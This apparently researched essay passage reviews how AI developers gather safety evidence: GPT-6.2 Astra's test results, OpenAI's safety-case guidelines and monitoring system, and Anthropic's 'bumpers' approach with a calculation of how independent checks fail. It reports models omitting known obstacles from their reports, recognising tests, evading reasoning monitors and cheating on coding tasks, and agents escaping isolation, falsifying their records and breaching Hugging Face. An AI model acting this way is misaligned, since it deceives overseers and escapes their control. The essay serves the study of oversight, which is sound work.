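OpenAI's next model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, came closer to a clean result. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from OpenAI, presents it as better than GPT-6 Astra at complex professional work, at less than a third of the cost on one benchmark. According to excerpts from the system card, OpenAI's report on its safety tests, in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly for a similar fault, though the fault in GPT-6.2 Astra may have been milder. GPT-6.2 Astra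 also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

thezvi argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading and the models more capable with each version. The first half of this is persuasive, since a test that a model recognises more often is weaker evidence than it used to be, even if the score stays the same. Whether the model is really less safe is another question, and the scores can't answer it. Comparing a model with its predecessor has a further drawback, because matching GPT-6 Astra is reassuring only if GPT-6 Astra was safe enough. Souly and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that, at least without the classifiers.

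### What OpenAI wants besides test results

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published initial guidelines called *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They apply only to training by reinforcement learning, not to a model's later use inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

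Much of the evidence in the guidelines concerns how OpenAI trains a model. Under the guidelines, staff and AI agents should search the training tasks for any that reward cheating, and adjust the automated graders to penalise it. The graders shouldn't see the model's written reasoning. If they did, training could teach the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, and monitors would lose a source of evidence. Developers should also track how often a model recognises tests, and stop if it exceeds set limits.

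Other evidence concerns the model's surroundings. OpenAI wants to have partly trained versions of the model attack the isolated environments meant to contain it, and to store records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter. During the Hugging Face incident, some agents had falsified parts of their own records. According to thezvi, the guidelines also ask for written dissents and for approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He considers the list a great improvement on current practice but doubts that completing all of it would make a sufficiently advanced system safe. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. Yudkowsky would presumably agree, because he thinks that when a safeguard catches something, an assumption has turned out to be false.

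By October, OpenAI was also using evidence from inside its models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system that begins with *activation probes*, which check a model's internal activity for suspicious patterns. Other models then review the model's reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the full record and decide whether to involve a person.

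OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through this system. It raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it ran the test, and the recorded agents couldn't react to the new monitors. A fairer test came on 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration error to reach the live internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, and has since built a control that can halt a model's outputs within 35 seconds.

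In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI says it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring during training, because it can't yet count on a model's good behaviour. After release, models reach more people and systems, and safety depends more on the models' own alignment. Evidence of alignment therefore matters most when isolation can no longer make up for a mistake, and much of that evidence still consists of behavioural tests. OpenAI plans to make searches by its auditing agents a core source of evidence for its safety cases. It also points out that safeguards which block bad actions make it harder to learn what a model would do without them. The classifiers that protect users of GPT-6 Astra, for example, hide some behaviour that Souly and colleagues could see only by switching the classifiers off.

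OpenAI is also letting outsiders examine more than outputs. In November it announced agreements with four organisations, which can receive unfinished models, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. The DeepMind reviewers found this kind of problem using only published material.

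By 1 December, OpenAI's leaders were proposing that every developer must show adequate safeguards before its models pass agreed levels of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they want the criteria for the first level to focus on how well people can monitor a model. They chose this because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. A safety case that depends on reading a model's reasoning could lose its support just as the model becomes more dangerous, and GPT-6.2 Astra's results suggest that this has begun.

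### Catching mistakes instead of ruling them out

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* accepts that developers probably won't have a convincing argument for safety in time. It proposes that they train a model as well as they can and examine it at several points with many different methods, such as red-teaming and analysis of its internals. If they saw a warning sign, they would look for the likely cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. They would repeat this until the warning signs stopped, then release the model and keep watching it.

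The essay argues that a proper science of alignment could take many years and that competition won't allow developers to wait. Existing training methods seem to work reasonably well, and the misbehaviour researchers had found by then mostly came from training mistakes they could understand. For example, Anthropic noticed that partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheated on coding tasks, and partly corrected this by changing the training. No single check would be reliable, but it would be very hard for a model to evade half a dozen good ones, because it would have to keep every trace of its intention out of its written reasoning and internal activity, and tell real opportunities to misbehave from many fake ones. The essay makes this claim only for systems about as capable as human experts.

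Suppose a misaligned model has an even chance of slipping past each of six checks. If the checks are independent, it passes all six with probability $q=(1/2)^6$, or about 1.6%. Now suppose that one misaligned model in ten has a kind of fault that none of the checks can detect. Then

$$q=0.1+0.9\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^6\approx 11\%,$$

and, as with Watts and Sokol's voting models, more checks of the same kind can't bring it below 10%.

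How worrying this is depends on how often training succeeds. Let $a$ be the chance that one attempt produces an aligned model, and suppose for simplicity that aligned models always pass. The chance that a model which has passed is misaligned is

$$\frac{(1-a)\,q}{a+(1-a)\,q}.$$

| Chance that a training attempt succeeds | Passing model misaligned, independent checks | Passing model misaligned, shared blind spot |
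|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5% | 10% |
| 1% | 61% | 92% |

With independent checks, developers would need about two attempts on average to get a model through if half of their attempts produce a safe model, and about 39 if only one in a hundred does. A long series of failures before a pass is therefore a bad sign. The calculation also assumes that the checks stay equally good, but each time developers retrain a model because a check caught it, they may remove the evidence and leave the fault. Anthropic acknowledges this selection pressure and guesses that a full set of excellent checks might stay reliable for thousands of rounds, while two or three checks could fail after a handful.

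The essay treats the checks as independent because they examine different things, but they can still share an assumption about what they need to detect. Reading a model's reasoning, probing its internal activity and offering it fake opportunities all work best against a model that intends harm. A model that causes damage as a side effect it never considered, as in Wentworth's argument, has no such intention to detect. Growing ability can also weaken several checks at once. The obstacles that the essay expects to stop a misaligned model include having to evade monitors of its reasoning and having to recognise tests. GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading such monitors in some tests, and it seemed to recognise tests more often. Astra is OpenAI's model, so this doesn't show that Anthropic's checks have weakened, but it suggests that the obstacles may not fail independently.

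Anthropic proposes to look for shared blind spots by having researchers who know all the checks train a deliberately misaligned model to get past them. A model that gets past them would reveal a gap. Anthropic describes a failure to produce one as only indirect evidence of safety, since the researchers can try only a few of the many ways a model could be misaligned.

Developers also have to correct a model before it does damage. In the essay, the main protection is examination before release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did harm during an evaluation. Developers who follow the bumpers approach need to test models where a failure can't hurt anyone outside, so OpenAI's decision to train its most advanced models without live internet access matters to this approach too.
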